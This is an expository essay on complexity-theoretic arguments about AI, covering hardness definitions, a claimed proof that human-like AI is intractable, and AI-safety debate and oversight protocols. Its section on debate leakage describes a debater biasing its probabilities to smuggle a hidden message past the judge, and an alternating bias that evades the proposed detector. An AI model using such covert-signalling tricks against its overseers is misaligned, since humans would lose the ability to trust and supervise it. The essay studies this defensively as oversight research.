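One repair is to use concrete numbers instead of asymptotics. We could call a problem hard for size s and time t if no program of at most s bits solves it within t steps. The 2003 definition of a hard AI problem limits only the running time, which is not quite enough, because a program with an idealised memory could quickly fetch any of 10³⁶¹ stored replies using a 1,200-bit address. We could set s using Aaronson's standard of efficiency, which is whether a physical system with about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ synapses could plausibly carry out the computation. At ten bits per synapse, s would be 10¹⁵ bits, or 125 terabytes, which rules out the lookup table for a five-minute conversation.

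Mathematicians can sometimes prove limits of this kind. Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer showed, in work published in full in 2002, that any circuit that decides the truth of every formula of up to 610 symbols in a certain logical language needs at least 10¹²⁵ components. A table of the answers exists in the abstract, but no physical machine could hold it or anything equivalent. People cannot decide all those formulas either, and nobody has proved a comparable bound for tasks that people do well.

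Reductions survive this change, but each one must now state how much it increases the running time. The lemma behind MATCHA already does this, and with 100 images the increase is a factor of 100. If we chain ten such reductions, the last program makes 10²⁰ calls to the first. Polynomial time lets theorists ignore these factors, but the resulting claims can be very wrong at any given size. In an example of Aaronson's, an algorithm that takes 1.00000001ⁿ steps counts as inefficient and one that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps counts as efficient. At n = 1,000, the first takes about one step and the second takes 10³⁰⁰⁰⁰.

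Another repair is to idealise the person instead of the program, by allowing unlimited paper and time. There are then infinitely many instances, but the person can carry out any algorithm, so the class of AI problems includes everything a computer can decide. If people cannot decide anything a computer can't, then no problem is AI-complete, including the Turing test. Suppose that C were complete and that some algorithm decided C in at most T(m) steps on inputs of length m. Any other AI problem would reduce to C in n^k steps for some k, with at most n^k questions of length at most n^k. For large n, running the reduction and answering its questions with that algorithm would take fewer than about 2ⁿ × T(2ⁿ) steps. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 that, for any computable time limit, some decidable problem takes longer. A person with unlimited paper and time could solve that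 problem, so it is an AI problem that does not reduce to C.

We could instead allow the person unlimited paper but only polynomial time. The class then contains all of P, and nothing else if a program can simulate the person. Aaronson asks whether pencil and paper should be allowed when a computer is not, and doubts that unaided people can solve even every problem in P efficiently. So a person without paper can handle only finitely many instances, but giving them paper means they add little to what the algorithm can already do.

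A third option is to require success only on a fixed share of instances drawn from a distribution D, as the 2003 definition does. Experimenters can then test a claim of hardness by sampling, but the threshold does not always exclude lookup tables. If 1,000 questions make up 90% of what a help desk receives, a table of 1,000 answers reaches a threshold of 90%. If instances are spread evenly over 10³⁶¹ conversations, a table of 10¹⁵ bits could store only about 10¹² replies, so even a threshold of one in a million would exclude it. Whether the threshold excludes tables therefore depends on D. A reduction also has to turn typical instances of one problem into typical instances of the other.

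### A theorem about learning to behave like a person

The most ambitious recent claim of asymptotic hardness is about building such programs, so it is close to Kalai's variant. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who tries to build such a system by applying machine learning to examples of human behaviour.

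Their formal problem is called AI-by-Learning. A situation s is a string of n bits and a behaviour is a string of m bits. B is the set of all behaviours, and B_s is the set of those that people might show in situation s. The engineer receives a number K and a way of drawing samples, each a situation paired with a behaviour, from a distribution D. The task is to find a program of length at most K for an algorithm A such that, with probability at least δ(n) over the sampling,

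Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

The fraction on the right is the chance of producing a human-like behaviour by guessing. Both δ(n) and ε(n) need only be non-negligible, meaning at least 1/n^d for some d once n is large enough.

This requirement is very weak. If ten of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, guessing succeeds 1% of the time. With n = 100 and d = 2, the algorithm has to succeed 1.01% of the time, and the engineer has to find such an algorithm in only one of every 10,000 attempts. Van Rooij and colleagues also grant the engineer perfect data, any learning method, including those not yet invented, and a guarantee that a suitable algorithm exists.

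They prove the result by reduction from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Here the samples are pairs (x, y), where x has n bits and y is a single bit, and the input includes a size limit k. The solver has a promise that one of two cases holds. Either some efficient program of size at most k always predicts y from x, or no program of that size, however slow, is right with probability above

1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)),

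where c is a constant between 0 and 1. For n = 10,000 and c = 1/2, the second term is 1/2¹⁰⁰. The question is which case holds. Although the cases could hardly be further apart, Shuichi Hirahara's work of 2022 implies that telling them apart is NP-hard.

Suppose a polynomial-time method M solves AI-by-Learning. We can use it to decide an instance of Perfect-vs-Chance by treating x as the situation and y as the behaviour, so that there are only two behaviours, and setting K = k. We let M learn from the samples and test the program it produces on fresh samples, then repeat this many times and keep the best program. In the first case a perfect program exists, so each run has a non-negligible chance of producing one that clearly beats a coin flip. If that chance is 1%, the probability that 500 runs all fail is less than 1%. In the second case no program of the permitted size can do noticeably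 better than chance, so none will pass the test. The procedure therefore separates the cases in polynomial time. That would give an efficient randomised method for every problem in NP, which almost nobody thinks possible. Van Rooij and colleagues call the conclusion that AI-by-Learning is intractable the Ingenia Theorem.

They infer that any system engineers build in the next few decades can be only a "decoy" that goes wrong in exponentially many situations. They argue that its resemblance to people will disappear under careful testing. They apply the same reasoning to single capacities such as language and reasoning, because these also operate on an unlimited range of situations.

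The inference is open to the finiteness objection. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that the problem may be solvable for small n, but argue that situations of human-level complexity will require astronomical resources. The theorem does not establish the n at which this happens, and NP-hardness alone is compatible with manageable requirements at every size that matters to people. To justify treating situations as unlimited, van Rooij and colleagues appeal to what people can do in principle, such as thinking infinitely many different thoughts or computing anything computable with pen and paper. But their conclusion is about what engineers can do in practice within decades, and they themselves warn against confusing what is possible in principle with what is possible in practice.

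### Whose distribution?

A larger gap is that the meaning of D changes. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that van Rooij and colleagues introduce D as the distribution of human behaviour, but their proof lets it be any distribution that a polynomial-time program can sample. The reduction needs the broader definition because it gives M the data of an arbitrary instance of Perfect-vs-Chance. A method may learn from human behaviour and still fail on such data. The theorem shows that no efficient method learns from every distribution of this kind. Theorists have known since the 1980s that, under standard assumptions, some efficiently computable functions cannot be learned efficiently from examples.

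Guerzhoy illustrates the problem by replacing human behaviour with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The proof uses no property of human behaviour, so it would equally show that learning to classify these photographs is intractable, yet neural networks learned to do so in 2012. It would also cover learning whether an image is darker or lighter than a fixed value. Van Rooij and colleagues distinguish such narrow tasks from general human cognition, but nothing in the proof depends on that distinction, and the instances it uses have only two behaviours to choose between.

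The mistake resembles calling one particular formula hard because satisfiability is NP-complete. A fast algorithm solves every formula whose clauses each contain at most two variables, even though these formulas are also instances of satisfiability. Human behaviour is likewise highly structured. For example, records of people playing chess almost always follow the rules of the game. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has ruled out that this structure makes human behaviour learnable.

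Van Rooij and colleagues restrict the theorem to distributions that an efficient program can sample, and Guerzhoy reads them as treating this restriction as significant. The restriction fits their assumption that human cognition is a computation. But it is not enough, because it still allows distributions that produce strings no person would ever write.

A more basic problem is that worst-case hardness cannot apply to a single distribution. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that a suitable program exists for human behaviour. A "learning method" that ignores its data and prints that program solves AI-by-Learning for human behaviour immediately, just as a table solves any finite problem. Nobody knows what to print, so a defender could reply that a real method has to work for every distribution that the engineer cannot rule out as the human one. This version of the claim is better, but it requires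 a mathematical description of those candidates and a proof that learning is hard even among them. The dispute depends on this step, which neither side has supplied.

The candidates would also have to be hard for methods that already favour the right kind of pattern. Convolutional networks, which succeeded on ImageNet, learn easily from photographs because their design suits the structure of natural images. Guerzhoy concedes that nobody may ever find a design that suits human behaviour equally well, but no theorem rules one out.

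In a later paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), Guerzhoy questions the assumption that P differs from NP. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures with language. He argues that if producing them is intractable unless P equals NP, then either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here. His earlier example suggests a third possibility, that the general problem is intractable but evolution faced an easy instance, like a formula with two variables per clause. Evolution also did not learn from samples of human behaviour, so its success is only indirect evidence about AI-by-Learning.

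One way to repair the theorem would be to find a part of human behaviour that is provably hard to learn. People can carry out algorithms, and some algorithms, such as cryptographic hash functions, scramble their input so thoroughly that it is almost impossible to infer the method from examples. Records of people computing such functions by hand might be unlearnable. Guerzhoy doubts that this would rescue the conclusion. If the records include the written intermediate steps, the learner can follow them. If they leave out a secret key, other people can't do the task either, so failing at it doesn't show that the learner falls short of human ability. And if the training data already contain code for the algorithms people use, the learner doesn't need to infer them from examples.

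## What has been proved when human judgement is treated as an oracle?

Shahaf and Amir's machines consult a person about steps that programs cannot do. Researchers who want people to supervise very capable AI systems have the opposite problem, because the machine can produce an answer but the person cannot tell whether it is right. They call this scalable oversight and have used complexity theory to study which answers a limited judge can check.

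### Debate with a limited judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. The systems, here called Alice and Bob, each state an answer and then take turns making short statements. The judge decides which gave the most true and useful information, and each system tries only to win. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. The judge never has to compare every destination, because each debater looks for the weakest point in the other's answer. The proposal depends on the empirical claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

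To study which problems debate could help a judge solve, Irving and colleagues replaced the person with a polynomial-time algorithm H. If H answers alone, it can solve the problems in P. If Alice may offer one supporting statement, H can solve the problems in NP, because her statement serves as a short proof that H can check. If Bob may then reply, Alice wins only if she has a statement that H accepts whatever Bob says, which as far as anyone knows covers still more problems. They proved that with polynomially many turns, debate covers PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. For every such problem, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play leads to the right answer.

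Counting primes shows how the debaters narrow a large question to one the judge can check. There are six primes below 16, but suppose Alice claims seven. She must divide her total between the two halves of the range, and she says there are four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. Bob disputes the upper half. Alice divides it into one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob disputes the second group. She then claims one prime in the pair 12 and 13, and another in the pair 14 and 15. Bob disputes the last pair, and Alice has to say that 15 is prime. Alice loses because 15 is not prime. The judge has done only a few additions and one primality test. For numbers of up to 100 binary digits, the debate would take 100 rounds, although there are about 10³⁰ numbers in the range.

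*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that for any problem debate can decide, the judge needs to inspect only O(log n) bits of what the debaters wrote, where n is the length of the question.

The PSPACE theorem for debate does not establish that a human judge could supervise systems that solve problems in PSPACE, although *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) calls that conclusion "tempting". The theorem assumes that the judge, H, is a program designed for each problem that never makes a mistake, and that the debaters play perfectly, however much computation that takes. Irving and colleagues describe their complexity results only as analogies.

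### HCH and the classes of other proposals

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is an idealised person who answers questions with the help of copies of themselves, each of whom can consult further copies. In a training method called imitative amplification, developers repeatedly train a model to imitate a person who can consult the current version of the model. If the training worked perfectly, the model would answer as HCH would.

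The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger compared several such proposals by the classes of problems they could handle, and *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (Hubinger, 2020) gives the updated list below. A proposal "accesses" a class if, for every problem in it, the person has a strategy that makes any optimally trained model answer correctly. Hubinger assumes that the person can solve any problem in P and nothing harder, that they can consult the model during training, and that the model has unlimited computing power and reaches the optimum. The classes are lower bounds, so a proposal may be able to handle problems outside its listed class.

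| Class | Problems it contains | Proposals |
|---|---|---|
| P | solvable in polynomial time | imitating a person |
| PSPACE | solvable with polynomial memory | debate |
| EXP | solvable in exponential time | amplification with weak HCH, approval-based amplification, recursive reward modelling, market making |
| NEXP | yes answers have proofs that a program can check in exponential time | debate with cross-examination |
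| R | solvable by any algorithm at all | amplification with strong HCH, market making with pointers |

In approval-based amplification, the model learns to win the approval of a person it also helps. In recursive reward modelling, earlier models help people evaluate the next one. In market making, one model predicts the conclusion a person will reach while another looks for arguments that would change the prediction. Strong HCH, unlike weak HCH, lets people pass on pointers to objects too long to read in full.

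In the proof for weak HCH, people simulate a Turing machine that runs for exponentially many steps. To find the machine's state after step i, a person asks copies for the state and the nearby symbols after step i − 1, then applies the machine's rules once. Each question is short, because even a step number as large as 2¹⁰⁰ has only 31 digits. But the chain of questions is as long as the computation, so at one second per person, 2¹⁰⁰ steps would take more than a trillion times the age of the universe.

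In this proof the person only follows a rule, and their judgement plays no part. The proof depends just as much on the assumption that the model is optimal. EXP provably contains problems that no polynomial-time program solves, so no machine anyone could build would be optimal on long instances. The proof gives no guarantee about a model that is not optimal.

These results are about checking answers, although the names of the classes could suggest that they are completeness results. The debate theorem assumes that the debaters can already solve the problem and shows that a weaker judge can recognise the right answer. The proof uses completeness only as a tool. Deciding who wins a game of alternating moves is PSPACE-complete, so a judge for that game, combined with reductions, gives a judge for every problem in PSPACE.

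### Why the theorems need new proofs

The proofs so far treat H as a program and use no facts about people. An oracle is a more faithful model of a person, because we can ask people questions but cannot inspect the procedure that produces their answers. However, some theorems about checking no longer hold in general when H is an oracle, including the theorem that the problems with interactive proofs are exactly those in PSPACE.

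That theorem, IP = PSPACE, seems to make the second debater unnecessary because it needs only one prover. Adi Shamir's 1992 proof turns logic into arithmetic, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "x and y" becomes x × y and "not x" becomes 1 − x, so "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). These expressions agree with logic at 0 and 1 but also have values at other numbers. For example, "x or y" equals −7 at x = 3 and y = 5. A lying prover has to commit to a wrong expression, and two different expressions of low degree agree at only a few points, so a check at a randomly chosen number almost certainly exposes the lie.

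The method requires access to the formula. We can ask a person whether a clause encoded in zeros and ones is misleading, but we can't ask what they would answer if one of the digits were a 3. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) point out that using such methods on human judgement would in effect require being able to "read the code" that implements it.

A simple case shows why a single prover is not enough. Suppose a prover claims that people would find none of the possible 20-character clauses misleading. At five bits a character, there are 2¹⁰⁰ clauses. If people would object to exactly one of them, a checker who asked about a million clauses at random would find it with a probability below 10⁻²⁴, and an honest prover could say nothing that a liar could not also say. An opposing debater can name the clause, and the checker can then settle the matter by asking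 a person about it.

The debate result relativises, meaning that it still holds when all parties can consult the same oracle, because its proof uses the judge only to answer a question at the end. A guarantee about human judgement likewise needs a proof that uses the human only to answer questions, so theorists cannot assume that results from ordinary complexity theory carry over.

### The stochastic human oracle

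Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) proved results of this kind in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. They represent a task as an oracle machine M, whose program is a set of instructions in ordinary language, and an oracle O that stands for human judgement. One example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The instructions are to find the studies, discard those with clear methodological flaws and analyse the rest. M queries O to determine whether a study has a clear flaw.

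The 2018 theorem allowed both debaters unlimited computing power. In doubly-efficient debate, the honest debater must be able to win with little more work than it takes to carry out M, even against an opponent with unlimited power. The judge must do far less work than the honest debater. If O always gives the same answer to the same question, Alice writes out all T steps of the computation, Bob points to a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The number of questions to O therefore does not grow with T. The protocol uses cross-examination, in which the participants can question copies of the debaters that have not seen the rest of the debate.

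People do not always give the same answer to a question, so the main theorem assumes that O is stochastic. O answers yes with a fixed probability that depends on the question, and each answer is independent of all the others, even when a question is repeated. Shahaf and Amir's version with errors used a single probability for a whole problem.

At each step, Alice states the probability that the next bit of the computation is 1. Alice and Bob then jointly generate a random number that neither can control, and use it to choose the bit. Bob can stop the debate at any step and claim that Alice's probability is wrong. The judge then asks people the question from that step many times and compares the share of yes answers with Alice's probability. For example, if Alice said that three-quarters of people would find a flaw in a study, she wins when the share who do is close enough to three-quarters.

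Small errors could still add up over many steps, so the theorem needs a stability condition. M is K-Lipschitz at O if, for every other oracle O′ and every input x,

|Pr[M^O(x) = 1] − Pr[M^O′(x) = 1]| < K · max_z |Pr[O(z) = 1] − Pr[O′(z) = 1]|,

where z ranges over all questions. If nobody's probability of saying yes changes by more than one percentage point, the probability that M outputs 1 changes by less than K points.

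The theorem covers every problem that a K-Lipschitz machine decides in T steps with questions of length l. The honest debaters need time O(K²T log T). The judge needs time O(K² + l log T) and O(K²) human judgements. If the right answer is yes, an honest Alice wins with probability at least 3/5, whatever Bob does. If it is no, an honest Bob keeps Alice's chance of winning to at most 2/5. Repeating the debate about 130 times and taking the majority verdict would reduce the chance of a wrong verdict to about 1% in either case.

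The number of human judgements doesn't depend on T, but the constant is very large. In the published protocol, the judge collects 192d² ln 100 answers to the disputed question, where d is 150K rounded up, which is about 20 million answers when K = 1. The judge has to detect an error of one part in 600, and even 100,000 answers would leave a standard error about that large. A tighter analysis might reduce the constants considerably. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked a version of the proof, with different constants, using the software Lean.

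K can be large. Suppose a contract is acceptable only if people approve each of its 1,000 clauses. If every clause is certain to be approved, the contract always passes, but if each has a 0.999 probability of approval, it passes only 37% of the time. K is then close to 1,000, and the judge needs about a million times as many answers as with K = 1. Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose laws and contracts as their motivating example because a single misplaced comma can cost millions, but such documents are the hard case for this theorem. M can lower K by putting each question to several people and taking the majority answer, but this fails for questions on which people are almost evenly divided. Compared with asking every question, the theorem reduces the number of answers needed only when K grows more slowly than √T.

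The protocol also works when Alice has to propose the plan herself, as long as people could in principle verify her whole argument through long reflection. It requires the honest debaters to predict human answers accurately, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede may overestimate what AI systems can do. It also defines the right answer as the one M gives when it consults O, so if people are wrong about a question, the protocol reproduces their mistake.

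### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In doubly-efficient debate, Alice has to write out the complete argument, whereas in the counting example she had to justify only the part that Bob disputed. The second approach is called recursive debate, and it fails if Bob can't tell which part is wrong.

A fast test can show that a number that is the product of two very large primes is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. In a debate, Alice can claim that such a number is prime, divide the possible factors into ten ranges, and say that each range contains none. Both debaters know that at least one of her claims is false, but neither knows which. If Bob picks a range at random, he will probably pick one that contains no factor. Beth Barnes described this as the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it had arisen in experiments.

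*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes Bob's task. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into q subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, only gives the probability that each one is true. Alice then chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. If she is right about the direction, she earns a reward proportional to his error. In the example, Bob can give each range a one-in-ten chance of containing a factor. Alice doesn't know which range contains one either, so she will probably choose a range without a factor, and Bob's estimate will be wrong by only 0.1. If she does the same in the next round, the error shrinks to about 0.01, so an obfuscated argument earns her almost nothing.

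An honest Alice must also win, which requires the argument to be stable. A step is ρ-stable if, whenever random errors affect each subclaim with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. Suppose two-thirds of studies support a drug and the conclusion is that a majority do. Errors would have to overturn a quarter of the favourable studies to reverse the conclusion, so ρ is 4. If the conclusion requires all q subclaims to be true, as in a mathematical proof, a single error can reverse it, so ρ is q.

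The main theorem shows that if Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable on nearly all questions, she can earn an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on nearly all of them, where d is the number of rounds. It also shows that for any strategy Alice uses, stable or not, some Bob can hold her average reward to about that amount multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly. Bob's circuit, which may consult Alice's strategy at every step, has size O(q2^(3q)nd²/η²), where η is the permitted margin of error. Alice therefore cannot win on average with false arguments, but she may lose with a true argument that is unstable.

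Debate saves work only if ρ is well below q, which requires many subclaims that support one another, but Bob's circuit grows exponentially with q. With nine subclaims, of which six are true and a majority is enough, ρ is 3. Over five rounds, ρ^d is 243, compared with 59,049 claims at the lowest level, but the factor 2^(3q) is about 134 million. The guarantee also holds only on average over questions, so verdicts on individual questions can be wrong. An earlier version of the paper defined stability through conditional probabilities, which caused an error in the main theorem. A July 2026 revision corrected it.

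Li and colleagues reach the same class of problems with a simpler protocol and stronger guarantees. If Alice claims that 66 of 99 papers support a conclusion when no majority does, at least 17 of the 66 claims are false. Bob doesn't need to know which ones, because if he picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a one-in-four chance of picking a false one. If Alice claims only 50 of the 99, one false claim would overturn the conclusion, so the rules let Bob win by showing that her argument is too sensitive, even if she is right. With five levels of argument and ρ = 4 at each, one debate has at least a 1/1,024 chance of catching a lie, so about 4,700 debates catch it 99% of the time. The full tree of papers would have about 9.5 billion claims at the bottom. The guarantee holds for each question separately, and honest play is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does.

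They also prove that no protocol of this kind can do much better. To reach the right verdict with an error below ε, Bob and the judge together need at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d answers from the human oracle, if all the lowest-level questions are different. The bound applies because the model treats the oracle as a black box. To improve on it, theorists would have to assume something about how human judgement works.

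### A correct verdict can still leak information

All these theorems concern whether the verdict is right. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, ask what else a debater can do while winning. In their example, the question is whether a bridge is unsafe, and one debater, Alice, also wants to suggest that neglected maintenance is to blame. She can prove that the bridge is unsafe using evidence chosen to point to maintenance.

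They analyse this in the doubly-efficient protocol. Alice estimates each probability honestly, then adds a small amount Δ if a hidden statement is true and subtracts Δ if it is false. If Δ is less than 1/(16d) and both debaters take enough samples, her chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the probability that M outputs 1. The information that the transcript reveals about the hidden statement grows at least in proportion to Δ²T until it reaches a fixed share of the total. This second result assumes that every step has a probability between 0.01 and 0.99 and that the judge was initially uncertain about the hidden statement.

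The leak is slow. With K = 1, Δ must be below 1/2,400, so Δ²T reaches 1 only after about six million steps. But a debate over a long computation could take that many steps, and the leak would not show up in the usual measure of success, which is whether the judge reaches the right verdict.

Holland and colleagues propose letting Bob also object if Alice's probabilities have deviated in one direction over the last W steps. They prove that an honest Alice still wins with probability at least 3/5 when the answer is yes, while one who adds a constant bias of at least 1/(d√W) wins with probability at most 1/150. With K = 1, a window of 256 steps is enough to catch a bias of 1/2,400. Alice could evade this check by adding Δ on odd steps and subtracting it on even ones. The average deviation would then be zero, but anyone who knew the pattern could still read the message. Holland and colleagues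 claim only to limit the strategy they studied and do not claim that the transcript stays confidential.

### How real judges compare with the oracle

Most experiments have tested whether debate helps a judge, not whether the judge behaves like the oracle in the theorems. Irving and colleagues used an image classifier as the judge and let the debaters reveal a few pixels of a handwritten digit. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues used human judges, who answered questions about a story they had not read while debaters quoted from it. The judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% under consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer.

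*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) attributes debate's advantage in such experiments to evidence that debaters reveal from the hidden text, and notes that tests in mathematics, coding and logic found smaller gains over consultancy. It examines whether debate gives a weaker judge a more accurate signal in fields where answers can be verified.

Jones and Bergen's three-party Turing test, which did not involve debate, allows a closer comparison between human judges and the oracle's assumptions. Its 284 participants played eight rounds each, which makes at most 1,136 rounds in total because every round needed two people. Even if the same AI system had appeared in all of them, the estimate of how often judges took it for the human would have had a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. The doubly-efficient protocol rejects Alice's figure if it is off by about 0.17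 points, even with K = 1, so an experiment of this size cannot show whether people's probabilities are as stable as the theorem needs. If those probabilities differ by one point between two groups of judges, an honest Alice who predicted the first group correctly would lose with the second.

The independence requirement is just as hard to meet. Someone who answers the same question twice will usually repeat the earlier answer, so each of the 20 million answers would have to come from a different person. These people could not discuss the question with each other, and the debaters could not have influenced them beforehand.

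Even judges who met both conditions could be reliably wrong. If 25 independent judges each mistook GPT-4.5 for the human with probability 73%, the rate among Jones and Bergen's interrogators, a majority vote would be wrong more than 99% of the time. The stochastic oracle model includes disagreement between people but takes their typical answer to be true. A debate that ended with the question "which of these two is the person?" would therefore satisfy the theorem and give the wrong verdict. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what debate can achieve when the oracle is wrong about some questions. The hope is that the debaters can break such a question into smaller ones that people answer correctly, but none of the theorems guarantees that these smaller questions exist.

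## What would a definition of "alignment-complete" have to contain?

The debate theorems concern whether a judge reaches the right verdict on a question. People who call a problem "alignment-complete" claim something different, that solving it would in effect solve the whole alignment problem. This sounds like a statement about reductions, but they seldom specify the class of problems, the kind of reduction or what counts as a solution.

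### From "FAI-complete" to "alignment-complete"

The older term is "FAI-complete", where FAI stands for "Friendly AI", an early name for a powerful AI system that acts in people's interests. LessWrong's *FAI-complete*, a wiki entry last edited in January 2013, calls a problem FAI-complete if solving it is equivalent to creating Friendly AI. According to the entry, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, holds that every safe design for a superintelligence is FAI-complete.

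The entry lists three designs proposed as safe. An "Oracle AI" would only answer questions, and is not an oracle in the sense of complexity theory. A "Tool AI" would make no decisions of its own and work like a calculator. Ben Goertzel's "Nanny AI" would have limited superhuman intelligence and use it to stop or delay anything more advanced.

Only the argument about the Oracle AI contains a reduction. Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that you could ask such a system "What should I do?" and, if it answered correctly, act on the answer. The reduction works only for a system that can answer that question. An Oracle AI limited to chemistry might be useful, but nobody could turn it into Friendly AI this way. The argument about the Tool AI is that it would have to make complex decisions, such as how many resources to use, and could go catastrophically wrong in many ways. This suggests that a safe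 one would be hard to build, but it doesn't show how to get from a Tool AI to a Friendly AI. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon claimed only that building a Nanny AI *could* require solving all the problems of Friendly AI.

Samin (2023), in *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*, explicitly defines alignment-complete problems as those that take a great deal of hard human work and whose solution would "essentially" solve alignment. Samin argues that aligning superhuman systems takes a certain amount of hard human thought, and that a system able to produce that much thought in a short time would itself be superhuman. Samin concludes that making such a system safe belongs to the same class of problems, so safely automating alignment research is alignment-complete.

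A commenter on Samin's post objected that the term is tautological, since any solution to alignment would be alignment-complete. They also asked why a narrow program that proves mathematical theorems useful for alignment should be as hard to make safe as a general superhuman system. A proof of a famous conjecture does start with lemmas that are much easier than the conjecture, but a lemma is not complete for the conjecture, because proving it leaves the rest of the work undone. Samin's claim is about systems that could do all of the hard work.

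*Alignment is not solved*, a post on the blog of the alignment researcher Jan Leike, describes the same step as a plan. It argues that people need only build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, rather than align a superintelligence directly. People could follow its work because alignment research is their own field.

### One reduction, two conclusions

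Samin and Leike rely on the same reduction, from full alignment to safe automated research. Leike treats it as a way to solve full alignment, the harder problem, while Samin concludes that automated research must be as hard as full alignment. Similarly, clique is NP-complete, so a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for all of NP. That is either a reason to look for such an algorithm or a reason to doubt that one exists.

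Pessimists about clique can point to decades of failed attempts on thousands of equivalent problems, but pessimists about alignment have to assume that full alignment is hard by every route, including automated research. Anyone who thinks automated research is promising will reject that assumption. *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?* argues that the success of automating alignment research depends on the automated researcher being easier to align than artificial general intelligence. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) rejects the idea that an "AI scientist" will solve alignment.

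Suppose solving full alignment directly would take people a million hours, and getting from a safe research assistant to full alignment would take 100,000 hours of human checking. If no route takes less than a million hours, building the assistant must take at least 900,000. But if people could build the assistant in 50,000 hours, full alignment would take 150,000. The reduction is valid in both cases, so we can't use it to determine which case is true.

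One commenter on Samin's post supplies the missing premise. They claim that, for some number of hours of complicated human thought, people would need at least as many hours to build a safe system that does the same work in, say, under 20 years. If so, the assistant saves no human work at that scale. Another commenter answered that checking work is often quicker than producing it, as when researchers review papers. The first commenter doesn't estimate the number of hours, so nobody can test the claim as stated.

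### Answering, checking and building

"The alignment problem" can refer to three forms of problem. Consider an AI system that approves or rejects a hospital's drug orders. An answering problem is to decide whether the system should approve a particular order for a particular patient. Debate and HCH address problems of this form, on the assumption that people's judgement settles each answer. A checking problem is to determine whether a finished system will ever approve a lethal order. A building problem is to produce a system that meets a specification, such as never approving a lethal order and never blocking a necessary one.

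Checking and building problems differ in logical form. A checking problem is to decide whether a given system behaves acceptably for every order, while a building problem is to decide whether any such system exists. If a program can quickly judge any single decision, and systems and orders have limited size, the checking problem is in co-NP and the building problem is in Σ₂P, which theorists believe is larger than both NP and co-NP.

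Either building or checking can be the harder task. A system that rejects every order never approves a lethal one, so a system with that kind of safety is easy to build, even if it's hard to check whether someone else's system has it. Finding the prime factors of a long number may take years, but multiplying them to check the answer takes a moment. A result about one form of the problem therefore doesn't automatically apply to another.

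### Checking whether a system is safe

Yao (2025) claims in *The Alignment Trap* that verifying the safety of an AI system is co-NP-complete. An instance is a policy π that maps inputs to outputs, and a function H measures how harmful each output is. The solution is yes if the policy is perfectly safe, meaning that H(π(x)) = 0 for every input x, and no otherwise.

The proof is a reduction from the tautology problem, which asks whether a formula of true-or-false variables is true under every setting of those variables. Given a formula, we construct a policy that treats its input as a setting of the variables and outputs "safe" if the formula is true under that setting and "unsafe" otherwise. The formula "x or not x" gives a perfectly safe policy, while "x or y" gives one that fails on one of its four inputs. The policy is perfectly safe exactly when the formula is a tautology, so a fast safety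 checker would also solve the tautology problem quickly. Checking is also in co-NP, because a single harmful input is a short proof that the policy is unsafe.

This argument is sound if a policy can be any small program and H is quick to compute. Yao instead assumes that the system can fit any pattern of answers on m inputs. A formula with m variables has 2ᵐ inputs, so for 30 variables the assumption covers 30 inputs out of more than a billion. Assuming that policies can be any small circuit closes this gap.

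Replacing H with a person changes the relevant class to co-NP for machines with a human oracle. One question to the person is enough to confirm that an input is harmful, and checking is still at least as hard as tautology. But the new class includes problems whose checks need many questions to the person, and Yao's reduction does not cover them. Checking is therefore co-NP-hard but has not yet been shown to be complete for the new class.

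Yao extends the theorem to systems that may fail at a rate of up to ε, but the proof requires ε to be below 1/2ᵐ, where m is the number of input bits. Yao argues that high-stakes uses will require failure rates of about one in a billion. At that tolerance, the theorem applies only to policies with at most 29 bits of input, and a computer can try all 537 million of those inputs. For inputs of 100 bits, the theorem covers only tolerances below about 10⁻³⁰. To check for a failure rate below one in a billion, a developer could instead test 4.6 billion random inputs. If none failed, they could be 99% confident of meeting the target, provided the test inputs resembled those in use and the tests would reveal every failure.

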